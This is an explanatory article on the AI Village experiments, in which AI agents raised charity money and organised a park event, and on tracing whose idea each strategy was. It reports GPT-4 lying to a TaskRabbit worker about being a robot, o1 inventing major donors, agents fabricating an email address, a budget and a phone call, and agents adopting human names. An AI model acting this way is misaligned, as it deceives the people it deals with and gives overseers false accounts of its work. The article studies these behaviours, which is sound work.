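# Public long-running experiments in which AI agents ask strangers for help

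## How the experiments work, and how to tell whose idea a strategy was

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals on the internet while anyone can watch. AI Digest, a charity that explains AI to a general audience, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025, at first as Agent Village. Other organisations started similar deployments in 2026. A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, a memory and a computer, so it can take actions as well as answer questions.

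The agents in the AI Village have collected money for charities, held an event in a park, sold merchandise and recruited participants for a study. They needed people for all of this, so they asked for help by email and on public websites. These requests are hard to interpret. Working out for itself that strangers could help is a different achievement for an agent from carrying out a suggestion, but it may send the same email in either case.

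### From a hundred agents to four

The format goes back to a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he suggested giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each agent pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the whole process. AI Digest started smaller, with four agents running for about two hours a day: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI. It also gave all four the same goal instead of letting them choose their own. They had to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, so part of every plan came from AI Digest from the first day.

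By the end of 2025, the experiment had grown to 11 agents running four hours a day. In 2026, Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reported 27 agents running eight hours a day.

AI Digest runs the AI Village to fill a gap in ordinary testing. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky points out that benchmarks measure narrow skills under controlled conditions and don't show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity". She describes events in the Village as existence proofs, documented cases which show that something can happen, but not how often or why. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo (2025) called the project a "qualitative benchmark" and announced a donation of $100,000. Kozobarich, who followed the agents as an outside observer, compares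 it instead to a field site. Her comparison is probably more accurate, because each goal is run only once and many influences act on it at the same time.

### One cycle of an agent

A model's scaffold is the software around it, which supplies the prompt, tools and memory and carries out the model's actions. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a single cycle, in which the scaffold sends the model a prompt. The prompt begins with a text by AI Digest about the agent's situation and tools. Next comes the agent's memory, which the agent has written for itself. The prompt ends with the latest messages in the group chat, the agent's latest actions, and the reasoning it wrote down as it took them.

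The model then replies in a fixed format that calls one tool, for example to click at certain coordinates, type text, or send a message to the group chat. A server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer and takes a screenshot. The screenshot goes into a new prompt, the model selects another action, and the loop continues.

To email a possible donor, the agent has to open Gmail, start a new message, fill in the address, subject and text, and press send, with a new prompt between each step and the next. This is slow, but each step leaves a written trace, so anyone who reads the log afterwards can often find where the idea first appeared.

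Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, that the scaffold was meant to "not get in the way" of whatever intelligence the models had, so AI Digest kept special tools to a minimum. Besides the mouse and keyboard, the models had a tool for typed commands. Models from companies other than Anthropic could also call a function that returned a button's position, because the older ones kept missing buttons.

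Each agent receives a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Agents can also put websites online. Some have used their Google accounts to sign up for Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service that produces and ships merchandise.

### What an agent remembers

A model can take in only so much text at once, and hours of clicks and messages would soon exceed that limit. About every 40 actions, the scaffold therefore prompts the agent to consolidate, which means writing down everything it wants to keep. The new note goes at the end of the existing memory, and the agent starts a fresh session with that memory but without the old details. When the memory becomes too long, the agent rewrites it in a shorter form. In mid-2025 the procedure was simpler, and an agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer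 session. Agents keep their memory from one goal to the next. An agent that notices it has forgotten something can also ask another AI, which reads the full chat transcript for the dates in question.

Kozobarich observed that when summaries are repeatedly shortened, conclusions tend to survive while the doubts and reasoning behind them drop out. In her example, from a game in which some agents secretly played saboteurs, the group voted out an agent called Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day an administrator explained that the failure had been genuine, but the agents let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

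A viewer's tip may therefore remain in an agent's memory weeks later as a bare plan, with no record that it came from a viewer. If the agent then acts on it, the plan will look like its own. Finding out whose idea it was requires looking beyond the current session and tracing the plan through earlier memories to the chat from the day it arose.

### How goals and other messages arrive

Operators are the people who run an experiment, set its goals and can message the agents. In the AI Village they announce a goal in the group chat, usually on a Monday, and add a reminder of it to each agent's prompt. In the kickoff message of 2 April 2026, reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), they first told the agents that their previous goal was over and suggested that they note this in their memories. In some weeks the operators only ask the agents to pick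 a goal, and then the question of whose idea it was applies to the goal as well as the strategy.

Steering messages are messages that the operators send while a goal is under way. According to Binksmith, they send one to four in a week of 20 running hours. They write when they must pause the agents to repair the scaffold, when an agent is confused about its environment for an understandable reason, or when the agents have strayed very far from the goal. Sometimes they let the agents stray to see what happens. The messages appear in the group chat, so an outsider can check them.

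However, operators can also influence agents without sending them a message. In the podcast interview, Binksmith recalled a period when the agents eagerly wrote Google Docs and tried to share them with each other, although they could have typed into the chat. He suspected that they did this because the prompt mentioned their Google accounts. When he told them in the chat that it was inefficient, they agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in LibreOffice on their own computers, where no other agent could read them. The prompt may well explain the Google Docs, but it can hardly explain the switch to LibreOffice. Binksmith's other explanation, that the agents were acting out what a human professional does, fits both.

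Viewers, who follow the experiment by choice, could also write in the agents' chat until mid-2025. Binksmith says that once the operators had closed the chat to viewers, they were confident that any strategy was the agents' own invention, and then corrects this to "probably". The agents still browse the web and have email addresses, and people and outside agents occasionally send them advice, though the agents often leave their email unread. Even "probably" seems too strong, because the agents still had the goal, the steering messages and one another's remarks to draw on.

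### Outreach, appeals and strangers

Outreach is any contact that an agent starts with someone outside the experiment. An appeal is a message or post that asks people for money, labour, attendance, information, publicity or permission. An unexpected thank-you email is outreach but not an appeal, while an email that asks a café to host a meeting is both. Since 2026, agents in the AI Village have needed the operators' approval to contact people who have not written to them first.

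Strangers are people who have no prior tie to the experiment and did not seek it out. A food bank manager who receives an agent's email is a stranger, while someone who donates after watching the agents for a month is a viewer. Viewers may give because they enjoy the show, so their donations are weak evidence of how an agent's appeal would fare with people who have never heard of it. Tekofsky acknowledges that viewers were often the agents' audience and customers, even for the late 2025 achievements she regards as almost fully autonomous.

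### Five possible origins

The idea for a strategy can have one of five origins, and each requires a different search of the log. In the AI Village, the log consists of the chat, actions, written reasoning and memories.

| Origin | What one has to find | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The assigned goal | The kickoff message or the reminder in the prompt names the step, or nobody could reach the goal without it | There are sensible ways to reach the goal that do not include the step |
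| The operators | A steering message, a passage of the prompt or a tool description contains the idea before the agent first mentions it | The operators' first mention of the idea comes later than the agent's |
| A viewer or correspondent | A chat message, email or comment contains the idea, and the agent had read it before it first mentioned the idea | The message came later, or the agent never opened it |
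| Another agent | A second agent mentioned the idea earlier, in the chat or in a shared file (the search then starts again with that agent) | The agent wrote the idea down before it could have seen the other's mention |
| None of these: the strategy is unprompted | A search of the goal, the prompt, the chat, the inbox, the shared files and the older memories turns up no earlier mention | Any earlier mention that the agent could have seen |

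Sometimes it is easy to tell whose idea a strategy was. On the first day of the experiment, a viewer asked o1 to play the word game Wordle, and o1 did. AI Digest's published log extracts for that goal show the request at 18:42, so the idea was clearly the viewer's. Other cases stay uncertain even with a full transcript. An earlier mention of an idea may have influenced an agent, but it doesn't prove influence, because two agents can think of an obvious idea separately.

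The unprompted category is the hardest to establish because it depends on finding no prompt, and that result is only as reliable as the records searched. AI Digest has opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, but most published accounts are recaps, which leave things out, or summaries written by a language model. The summary of the first goal, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. A recap that mentions no suggestion from a viewer is therefore only weak evidence that no viewer made one.

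The agents' written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of whose idea a strategy was, either. Tekofsky reports that a review of 109,000 summaries of this reasoning found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. It also found self-serving falsehoods with no sign of intent in the reasoning. If an agent's reasoning can omit an intention to deceive, it can presumably also omit the source of an idea.

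### What the goal implies, and what the model already knew

When an agent with the goal of raising money asks a company for a donation, the request itself comes from whoever set the goal, because the only way to raise money without earning it is to ask someone. The agent's own ideas can include the channel (an email, a post, a press release), the choice of company, and the wording. The same holds for an event, which needs guests, and for a shop, which needs customers. The search has to cover each part separately, since the parts may well have different origins. An appeal for money during a chess tournament would be much stronger evidence that the agent had the idea itself, because playing in a tournament doesn't require raising money.

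It is also hard to tell whose idea a strategy was because the text a model learns from includes plenty of advice on raising money. During the first fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to send thank-you emails to donors because, Tekofsky writes, such emails are known to increase later donations. Her account doesn't mention an operator or viewer proposing this, so the strategy seems to have been unprompted, but it wasn't new, since charity handbooks commonly recommend it. The agent didn't have the donors' addresses and hadn't checked whether it could send the emails, but it drafted the whole email and made up an address to send it to. A human had to point out that the address did not exist.

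"Unprompted" therefore means only that nobody in the experiment supplied the idea, not that the agent invented it. If the log shows that the agent happened to read a web page suggesting the idea, the agent likewise deserves less credit for it, even though nobody told it to follow the page.

### The TaskRabbit worker of 2023

The best-known story of an AI system enlisting a stranger predates the AI Village, and it shows how much it can matter who came up with each part of a strategy. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could gather resources and sustain itself without human help. In one trial, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether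 it was a robot. The model said that it wasn't and that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI published only an outline of the test, and Vice reported that GPT-4 had deceived a real person "in order to get what it wanted done".

ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* prints most of the exchange and shows that the humans contributed a lot. They explicitly told the model to hire a person to open an account for it on a particular website. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser at that stage, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed, and was lenient when a command was unclear.

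The researcher also intervened when a puzzle blocked the login to the account the worker had opened. The model reasoned that it could delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself. The researcher replaced that line of reasoning with the observation that the worker knew how to solve such puzzles. The model went back to the worker with a further request only after this change.

The model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked the worker from a list and worded the messages. Afterwards it left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip. It also came up with the excuse itself. Just before answering the question about robots, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make something up. The attempt failed in practice. The worker solved two puzzles, but the second answer came too late to use, and the researcher did not want to press the worker further.

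On the five-way division, the idea of hiring a person came from the assigned goal, and the idea of going back to the same person came from the researcher, acting as the operator. The price, the wording and the lie came from the model. Only the lie would alarm a reader, and the published transcript contains no instruction to tell it. But the humans had already given the model a false name to use, and ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, so even the lie can only provisionally be called "unprompted".

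ARC Evals deliberately allowed help when a model got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, to explore abilities just out of reach, though its later evaluations did not use such help. The trial still shows that a model could lie to a worker to get a job done, but it is no evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring one.

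## The first fundraiser, April and May 2025

*My pitch for the AI Village* quotes the agents' first goal as "choose a charity and raise as much money for it as you can". By 9 May 2025 they had collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International, whose programmes include vitamin A supplements for children, and $503 for Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive medicine during the malaria season. The agents appealed for donations on two donation pages, on Twitter, in a press release, on a forum and in emails to individuals. Most of these appeals reached hardly anyone outside the experiment, and the money came mainly from people already watching it.

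### Two charities and two donation pages

The agents picked Helen Keller International on the first day. GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good a charity does per dollar, had put the cost of saving a life through its vitamin A programme at about $3,500, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited that figure in the chat. Binksmith, in *Introducing the AI Village*, wrote that the agents chose after "much deliberation" and that o1 made a comparison spreadsheet, but the deliberation was brief according to AI Digest's machine-written log summary. The agents did look at other charities. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* quotes a message in which that agent reported a Forbes list of the charities with the most private donations, headed by Feeding America. The agents chose by cost per life, although a famous charity from that list might have raised more money.

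Claude 3.7 Sonnet then opened a page on JustGiving, a website where individuals collect money for charities. Meanwhile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to do the same and got stuck at a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, viewers told it that ticking the box was its own decision. It tried several times, each time concluding that it could not complete the check. Tekofsky describes both Claudes as refusing to tick such boxes, so it is unclear how Claude 3.7 managed to register.

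The appeal on the JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* is short and conventional. It cites GiveWell, claims that the supplements cut child mortality by up to 24 per cent, and sets a target of $3,500, enough to save perhaps one child. The text is in the first person and doesn't mention AI, so a visitor who had never heard of Claude could have taken "Claude Sonnet" for a human fundraiser. The operators later said that the agents had been upfront about being agents wherever they dealt with humans, which isn't quite true of this page.

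Restrictions on cross-border donations kept some European donors from giving to Helen Keller International, so the agents opened a second page for Malaria Consortium, also with a target of $3,500. GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life saved was about the same for both charities. On the JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, they introduced themselves as a team of AI agents and explained why the page existed. They also promised that all of each donation would go directly to the charity's life-saving work. This contradicts the small print on the same page, under which charities pay JustGiving a fee and may spend the money on whatever they like. According to another notice, Malaria Consortium had neither agreed to the appeal nor reviewed its text.

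The first page follows from the assigned goal, since online donors need somewhere to pay. The agents appear to have added the $3,500 target themselves. They may have learned of the restriction that led to the second page from a frustrated donor, or one of the agents may have read about it. AI Digest's published extracts don't show which.

### How long it lasted and when the money came in

Tekofsky gives the length of the fundraiser as 30 days, while the figure in AI Digest's log summary is 38. Both are right, because 30 counts the days on which the agents ran and 38 counts every calendar day, as the site's day numbers do. GPT-4.1 joined on 15 April, which is Day 14 in AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*, and o3 joined on 16 April, which is Day 15 in AI Digest's *o3*. Day 1 was therefore 2 April, and the fundraiser closed on Day 38, 9 May. That period has 28 weekdays, and the other two days were probably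 weekend sessions. Binksmith's early post announced that the agents would run every day, and AI Digest's *o1* lists 13 days in the experiment over a stretch with only 11 weekdays. Tekofsky mixes the two counts by placing an event on Day 35 of what she calls a 30-day run.

Notes that the agents and operators made along the way show how the total grew.

| Date in 2025 | Helen Keller International | Malaria Consortium | Combined | Who recorded it |
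|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 April | not given | not given | $300 | Binksmith |
| 15 or 16 April | not given | not given | $400 | o1, in its memory |
| 23 April | $1,451 | $253 | $1,704 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its memory |
| 9 May | $1,481 | $503 | $1,984 | the agents, in their last public appeal |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded a combined total of $1,678 on 23 April, but its two subtotals add up to $1,704. The difference is roughly the value of a £20 gift on its list of donors, so it had probably updated one line but not the other. Other sources give different figures. JustGiving shows $502.26 for Malaria Consortium instead of $503, perhaps because donors paid in pounds, euros and dollars. The machine-written biography of Claude 3.5 Sonnet credits it with $400, although the agent's own memory on the same page records more than four times as much. In 2026 the agent gemini-3-1-pro corrected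 its belief, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, that the first fundraiser had raised only $232, a number it had seen on one agent's page.

About two thirds of the money, some $1,300, arrived in the week or so before 23 April. Tekofsky's recap doesn't link this jump to any particular appeal. In the remaining two weeks or so, the Helen Keller International page gained one supporter and $30, and the Malaria Consortium page gained about $250, so the later appeals can have brought in at most about $280.

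### Twitter

Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a Twitter account on the first day and posted regular updates. The account's profile picture came from ChatGPT and showed four AI agents in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Binksmith notes that a viewer had suggested it. By 23 April the account had 177 followers. When someone asked Claude 3.7 to update the account, it spent three computer sessions writing plans for the updates before it posted one. The other agents did worse. Twitter blocked o1's attempt to log in to an account as suspicious, and GPT-4.1 took on the task of creating an account but then dropped it.

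The agents' most inventive appeal was a run of posts about "Mosquito Executives", a parody in which a mosquito company's managers panic because people are donating to malaria prevention. In a post of 6 May, the chief executive sends all staff an emergency memo about disastrous second-quarter projections. According to AI Digest's log summary, which gives no numbers, the parody drew the agents' best engagement. If the posts date from the fundraiser's last weeks, as the 6 May post suggests, they can't have brought in much more than the $250 that Malaria Consortium gained after 23 April, and some of that surely had other causes. On the last day, both of the agents' Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible.

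The joke was plausibly unprompted, since nobody in the summary suggests the idea. But a one-page summary of 38 days would probably have left out a passing remark in the chat. Opening a Twitter account is such an obvious step for a fundraiser that two agents and many viewers could have thought of it separately.

Claude 3.7 also hosted an "ask me anything", a public question-and-answer session. According to o1's memory, the session took place on Twitter and the team had already held it by mid-April, when the total stood at $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied plans for the session and a document of questions and answers, which it kept revising. It is unclear whose idea the session was. The session may have won followers who gave later, but it can't have brought in more than a few hundred dollars at the time. The format suits people who have already heard of the host, so it was a poor way to reach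 strangers.

### The press release

A press release, by contrast, goes to journalists who have no tie to the experiment. The agents struggled to send one. Over six days, o1 tried to send a single email with a PDF attached. On different attempts, it got the recipient wrong, lost the subject line after correcting the recipient, attached the wrong type of file, or opened the window for inserting photos. Once, it typed the right address for the Swiss news outlet *Blick* and pasted in the text, but the subject line ended up in the "To" field and it didn't send the email. For weeks, other agents also put the subject in the address field and the body in the subject field.

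Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a different problem with the same press release. For days it announced, in identical words, that it had just finished the draft. It noticed that it was repeating itself and opened a computer session to break the habit, but it kept making the same announcement.

Claude 3.7 did eventually send a press release, according to Tekofsky, and o1's memory mentions its distribution. On 15 April, o1 was checking for replies and searching the quarantined mail for a bounced message from a press address at "localnews", which looks more like a guess than a real newsroom's address. AI Digest's accounts mention no reply or article, so the press release probably brought in nothing.

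Charity campaigns often use press releases, so an agent could easily have proposed one from general knowledge. The choice of a Swiss outlet is odder and might mean that a viewer suggested it. However, o1's draft mentioned the option for donors in the EU and Britain, so o1 may have been looking for European media. The full transcript would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

### Earning the right to post on Reddit

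The agents divided the social media platforms among themselves, and o1 got Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums. Users there collect "karma", points earned when others vote for their posts and comments, and many forums don't let newcomers post until they have enough. o1 planned to comment first and appeal for donations once it had enough karma to post in relevant forums.

This was the most forward-looking plan the agents tried, because in its first stage they would ask nobody for anything. o1 could barely carry it out. Several of its comments were visible only to itself, and it scrolled through threads looking for others that did not exist. After five attempts it posted one in a thread that compared it favourably with another OpenAI model. In the comment, o1 identified itself, thanked people for the mention and offered to answer questions. Then Reddit suspended the account for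 being a bot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the operators' help address about it. The appeal for donations never appeared, so the plan raised no money.

o1 took on Reddit by arrangement with the other agents, so the choice of platform came from another agent or from the group. The plan to build up karma first may have been o1's own. Tekofsky presents it that way and mentions no suggestion from a human, though advice to build up karma before promoting something is common on the web, and o1 had presumably seen it in training. The plan is a mild example of a strategy that safety researchers would like to trace carefully, in which an agent builds up standing with people so it can ask them for something later.

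### The EA Forum

On the last day, Claude 3.7 posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. In the post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, it reported that the collection for Helen Keller International had 17 supporters and the one for Malaria Consortium had nine, and that together they had raised 28.3 per cent of their joint $7,000 target. It asked readers to donate in the final hours and to share the links with friends, family and colleagues.

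The post had weaknesses as an appeal to effective altruists, who tend to check numbers. It puts vitamin A supplements at about $1 per child per year, but then claims that $100 protects about 67 children from vitamin A deficiency, when the figure should be about 100. The agent seems to have mixed up the two charities, because dividing $100 by $1.50, the post's price for a cycle of malaria treatment, gives 67. The post also doesn't mention that AI agents were running the fundraiser, which was the most unusual thing about it. The only hint is the name Claude Sonnet in the links.

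The post drew one comment, which advised against donating through JustGiving and linked to a newspaper article about the site's fees. The totals in the post match the final totals, so it added nothing to either donation page. It is again uncertain where the idea of posting on the EA Forum came from. Anyone familiar with the movement, whether a language model or a viewer, would think of the forum for a campaign built on GiveWell's figures.

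### Emails to individual people

In the last three hours Claude 3.7 also wrote to individuals. It reported in the chat that it had emailed a user called Number72 about "their 1 SOL offer" for Malaria Consortium (SOL is a unit of the cryptocurrency Solana). It also said it was composing a message to another user, @parafactual. Number72 had evidently made the offer before the email, so Claude 3.7 was only following up on someone else's idea. AI Digest's summary doesn't mention whether the money arrived. A gift in cryptocurrency might have bypassed JustGiving and so been missing from its totals.

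An earlier offer had a similar origin. According to o1's memory, ConvincingLark, whose name follows the same pattern as those of other viewers in the chat, had proposed to match donations at 200 per cent up to a limit. Matching is a well-known way to encourage other donors, and here the idea came from a human rather than the agents.

o1 claimed to have found larger donors of its own. When someone called Adam, presumably Binksmith, pressed it about its strategy and its "major donors", it described three philanthropists who had supported Helen Keller International before, along with a family foundation. Faced with doubts, it answered that it was not at liberty to confirm anyone's identity. None of these donors existed. Anyone counting appeals from the agents' own reports would have included an approach to wealthy donors that never took place.

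Claude 3.7 also sent a thank-you email, apparently unprompted, to a made-up address, and it reached no donor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's surviving list of donations includes names, amounts and short messages but no email addresses, so the agents had no evident way to thank donors by email.

### What the viewers did

Viewers could talk to the agents at any time during the fundraiser, and the agents usually did what viewers asked. Besides playing Wordle on the first day, they played a drawing game, watched cat videos and planned a four-day trip to Warsaw. Claude 3.7 built a version of the arcade game Arkanoid for an Italian viewer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote math exercises in Spanish for somebody's daughter. One viewer got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explore the connection between effective altruism and EA Sports, a video game maker. Another inspired an attempt to create a page on OnlyFans, a subscription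 site best known for pornography. The operators began moderating the chat earlier than planned.

The agents sometimes refused requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to play Arkanoid or write controversial tweets, and steered the conversation back to the fundraiser. It also declined when a user asked whether it wanted an upgrade to a newer model. On 24 April, the operators replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

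Some of the humans in the chat helped the agents. They suggested the profile picture, offered money, and coached the agents through the sharing window in Google Docs with instructions as basic as "just add the email addresses, nothing else". According to Tekofsky, the agents also spent so much time on documents, progress trackers and reports that the operators at AI Digest had to urge them to do something else. The fundraiser had human help throughout, and AI Digest included only the more entertaining examples in its recaps.

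### Who gave, and what the total measures

Writing for the operators nearly a year later, Tekofsky (2026) reported in *More capable AI, less money raised* that humans who watched the agents' progress had been "the main source of donations" in 2025. She said the main reason newer and more capable agents raised only $510 in 2026 was that fewer people followed along.

She gives no breakdown, and shortly after the fundraiser the operators said they hadn't asked donors for their reasons. But the few donor records that survive support her. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory lists four gifts to Malaria Consortium. Two came from ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, which again look like the names of chat viewers. Two of the four donors left messages, both of which praised the agents and didn't mention malaria: "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!"

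Most of the $1,984 came from the experiment's own audience, so the total mainly measures how much viewers enjoyed or admired the experiment, rather than how strangers respond to appeals from AI. AI Digest had gathered that audience through its website, newsletter and Twitter feed, and this publicity probably raised more for the charities than any appeal by an agent. The agents still helped by choosing the charities, building the donation pages and finding a way for Europeans to give. They also kept the audience entertained, and an hour of playing Wordle and Arkanoid with viewers quite possibly raised more than an hour spent on the press release.

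### The criticism of $8.27 an hour

A critic on the EA Forum concluded from the recap that human fundraisers needn't worry about AI replacing them soon. Four agents working two hours a day for 30 days raised $1,984, or $8.27 for each of their 240 hours of work. The critic added that human moderators had helped, that the computing had probably cost more than the agents raised, and that some donors may have given out of pity. The critic also noted that the post on the EA Forum had no upvotes when the experiment ended.

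The division is correct, but the result depends on what counts as an hour of work. The whole experiment ran for about 60 hours, which gives $33 per hour. Averaging over four agents also credits money to some that hardly worked. GPT-4o kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours as soon as the day's session began, until the operators replaced it with GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 opened the first donation page, ran the Twitter account and wrote the forum post, so one could credit it with most of the $33.

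The critic was right about costs. The operators put computing and infrastructure at about $3,700 a month, excluding their own developers' work, so the fundraiser cost more than twice what it raised. They replied that they had wanted to see how well agents could raise money, not to show that agents were an efficient way to do it, and that they thought the agents had done surprisingly well. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment. But because the main donors were viewers, even $8.27 an hour overstates what the agents' appeals would have earned from people who had never heard of them, a problem neither side raised at the time.

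### What the operators concluded

AI Digest used software to summarise 60 hours of footage from four screens and a chat, then drew general observations from the summaries. In her recap, Tekofsky rates the agents as moderately successful at working together. They chose a charity jointly, made memes for each other's accounts and divided the platforms among themselves, but they duplicated work on the donation tracker and repeatedly failed to share images.

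She also found that agents have trouble using parts of the internet. Some of the obstacles were deliberate, such as Reddit's suspension of o1, but many were ordinary buttons and forms designed for people. These obstacles make it hard to judge how persuasive the agents were, because so few of their appeals reached anyone. o1's press release, for example, never reached a journalist.

Her other two observations are that the agents were bad at setting priorities and that they often misunderstood their own situation. Besides the invented email address, she cites their discovery on Day 35 that each agent had its own computer. Until then they had believed they were all using the same one at once. Tekofsky expected agents to get better at working together, and AI Digest planned to bring in stronger models as companies released them.

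## Finding a venue, a host and guests for a park event, May and June 2025

The agents did almost everything for the fundraiser on websites, but their next goal required people to gather in one physical place. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear "Resonance", an interactive story the agents had written. The agents had aimed for 100 guests and spent weeks looking for a hall. The chat was still open to viewers, and humans supplied several of the ideas that made the event possible, including the idea to hold it.

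### Whose goal it was

On the weekend after the fundraiser, the operators left the agents alone to look back on it and plan their next project. According to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, the agents began a campaign called "One-Million-Reach", with slogans, memes, a social media calendar and email templates. The summary does not mention an in-person event.

On Monday 12 May, the operators gave the agents a holiday. o3 proposed that they take turns adding sentences to a story, and they had written more than 150 by the next day. Binksmith then asked the agents to discuss their next big goal and passed on four suggestions from viewers: making a website about AI safety, playing Pokémon, writing interactive fiction, and holding an in-person event for 100 people. The event was his favourite, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*.

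The agents wanted to write an interactive story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the operators "gently pointed out" that this might be a slightly underwhelming project for a team of leading models. The agents then proposed combining the story with the 100-person event that someone had suggested on Twitter. On 14 May they settled on "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person".

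Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the agents had ended up "gluing together" suggestions from fans. That may give them slightly too little credit, since they were already writing fiction before he passed on any suggestions. GPT-4.1 drafted the whole story in the chat within hours, without help. But the agents had to ask people for help with the event, and the idea for that half of the goal came from a stranger on Twitter, with a push from the operators.

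### Eight emails and an imaginary budget

o3 took charge of finding a venue. On 15 May it found three places on Peerspace, a site for renting rooms, at prices from $460 to $920. When someone asked how the agents would pay, it mentioned "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith replied that no such card existed, and the agents switched to talking about crowdfunding and ticket sales. They also believed they had a budget, which Binksmith later put at about $2,000 and which o3 had made up as well. They ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets and checked them for wheelchair access and audiovisual equipment.

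This research led to eight emails to venues in 26 days. o3 sent one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined in late May, sent four. The 26 days are probably the days the agents ran, because there are 26 weekdays between 14 May and 18 June. At two hours a day, the team averaged one email to a venue every six and a half hours of running time.

Claude 3.7 got furthest, negotiating with a venue by email until it learned that the price was $7,500. The venue was probably The Melody SF, which quoted $7,500 to $15,500, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*. Other venues required permits or proof of charitable status, or needed more notice. The agents found a free room at the Oakland public library, but the library closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays and they had planned to start at 7 pm.

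Binksmith recalled in the interview that the agents got no replies from real venues, which doesn't fit with the quote. The agents also wrote to Lighthaven, a conference venue closely tied to the AI safety community. It declined, partly because the terms were poor and partly because its staff felt an event there would be more "fake" than one at a mainstream venue. A viewer had probably suggested Lighthaven, since the operators later thought the agents would be very unlikely to approach it unless someone in the chat mentioned it.

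Binksmith also remembered a viewer suggesting that venues might be treating the emails as spam because they came from "Claude 3.7 Sonnet". The agents then gave themselves human names, with Claude 3.7 becoming Claude Sinclair and o3 becoming Olivia Zhao. AI Digest calls the names "self-appointed". The agents did choose them, but only after the viewer had given them a reason to. The published accounts don't show whether any venue received an email signed with one of these names. If one did, the email hid the fact that an AI was asking for help.

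On 10 June, Binksmith told the agents to stop spending time on venues, pick a public park without applying for a permit, and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park almost immediately. Weeks earlier, it had searched the San Francisco parks department's website for free venues and found a 280-seat building that required 30 days' notice, but apparently no agent had proposed meeting outdoors.

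The failed search is weak evidence of how venues respond to AI agents. A human with no money who wanted a room for 100 people at a few weeks' notice would also have had trouble, and even a good appeal could easily have failed after only eight emails.

### A phone call nobody could make

Opus 4 had proposed the Oakland library after the agents gave up on paying for a venue. When the library didn't answer their emails, Opus 4 concluded that they would have to phone, but the agents had no way to speak or listen. In principle they could have connected a speech program to an internet phone service, but even many people would have found that hard.

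Opus 4 recognised that it couldn't make the call. Claude 3.7 emailed the operators to ask them to make it. o3 said it would handle the calls, and Binksmith recalled that it once claimed to be on the phone with his colleague Zak.

Ten minutes after Claude 3.7's email, a viewer in the chat offered to phone the library. While they were working out what to say, the viewer pointed out that the agents could book the room online. No published account mentions anyone phoning the library. The agents weren't sure they would find another volunteer, so they tried to open accounts with Zoom, Google Voice, Twilio and TextNow. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still trying to get into TextNow after the agents had moved the event to a park and no longer had anyone to call.

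The agents decided on their own to ask the operators for help, although the prompt had made this easy by listing the help desk's address. The better solution came from someone they hadn't emailed. At this stage the agents often got help just by discussing their problems where viewers could read them. Opus 4 kept a list in its memory of which people in the chat were helpful and which it should not trust. Binksmith thought people helped because the models were likeable and because it was endearing to watch something that seemed intelligent struggle with a task.

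### How the agents found a host

Once the agents had a park, the operators told them that a person would come to stream the event on the video site Twitch. The agents would have to find someone themselves to run anything they wanted to happen on site. At least in the published record, then, the operators introduced the need for a host. The need was arguably already part of the goal, since any event in a park needs a human to run it, but this was not obvious to every agent. Even on the day of the event, o3 kept insisting that it could go to the park and read the story itself.

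To find a host, Opus 4 emailed two people who had registered for the event, and both said yes. Claude 3.7 posted a request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo answered it before the agents had settled on either of Opus 4's volunteers. No account mentions a human suggesting the emails or the tweet, so both seem to have been unprompted, though the accounts are only recaps.

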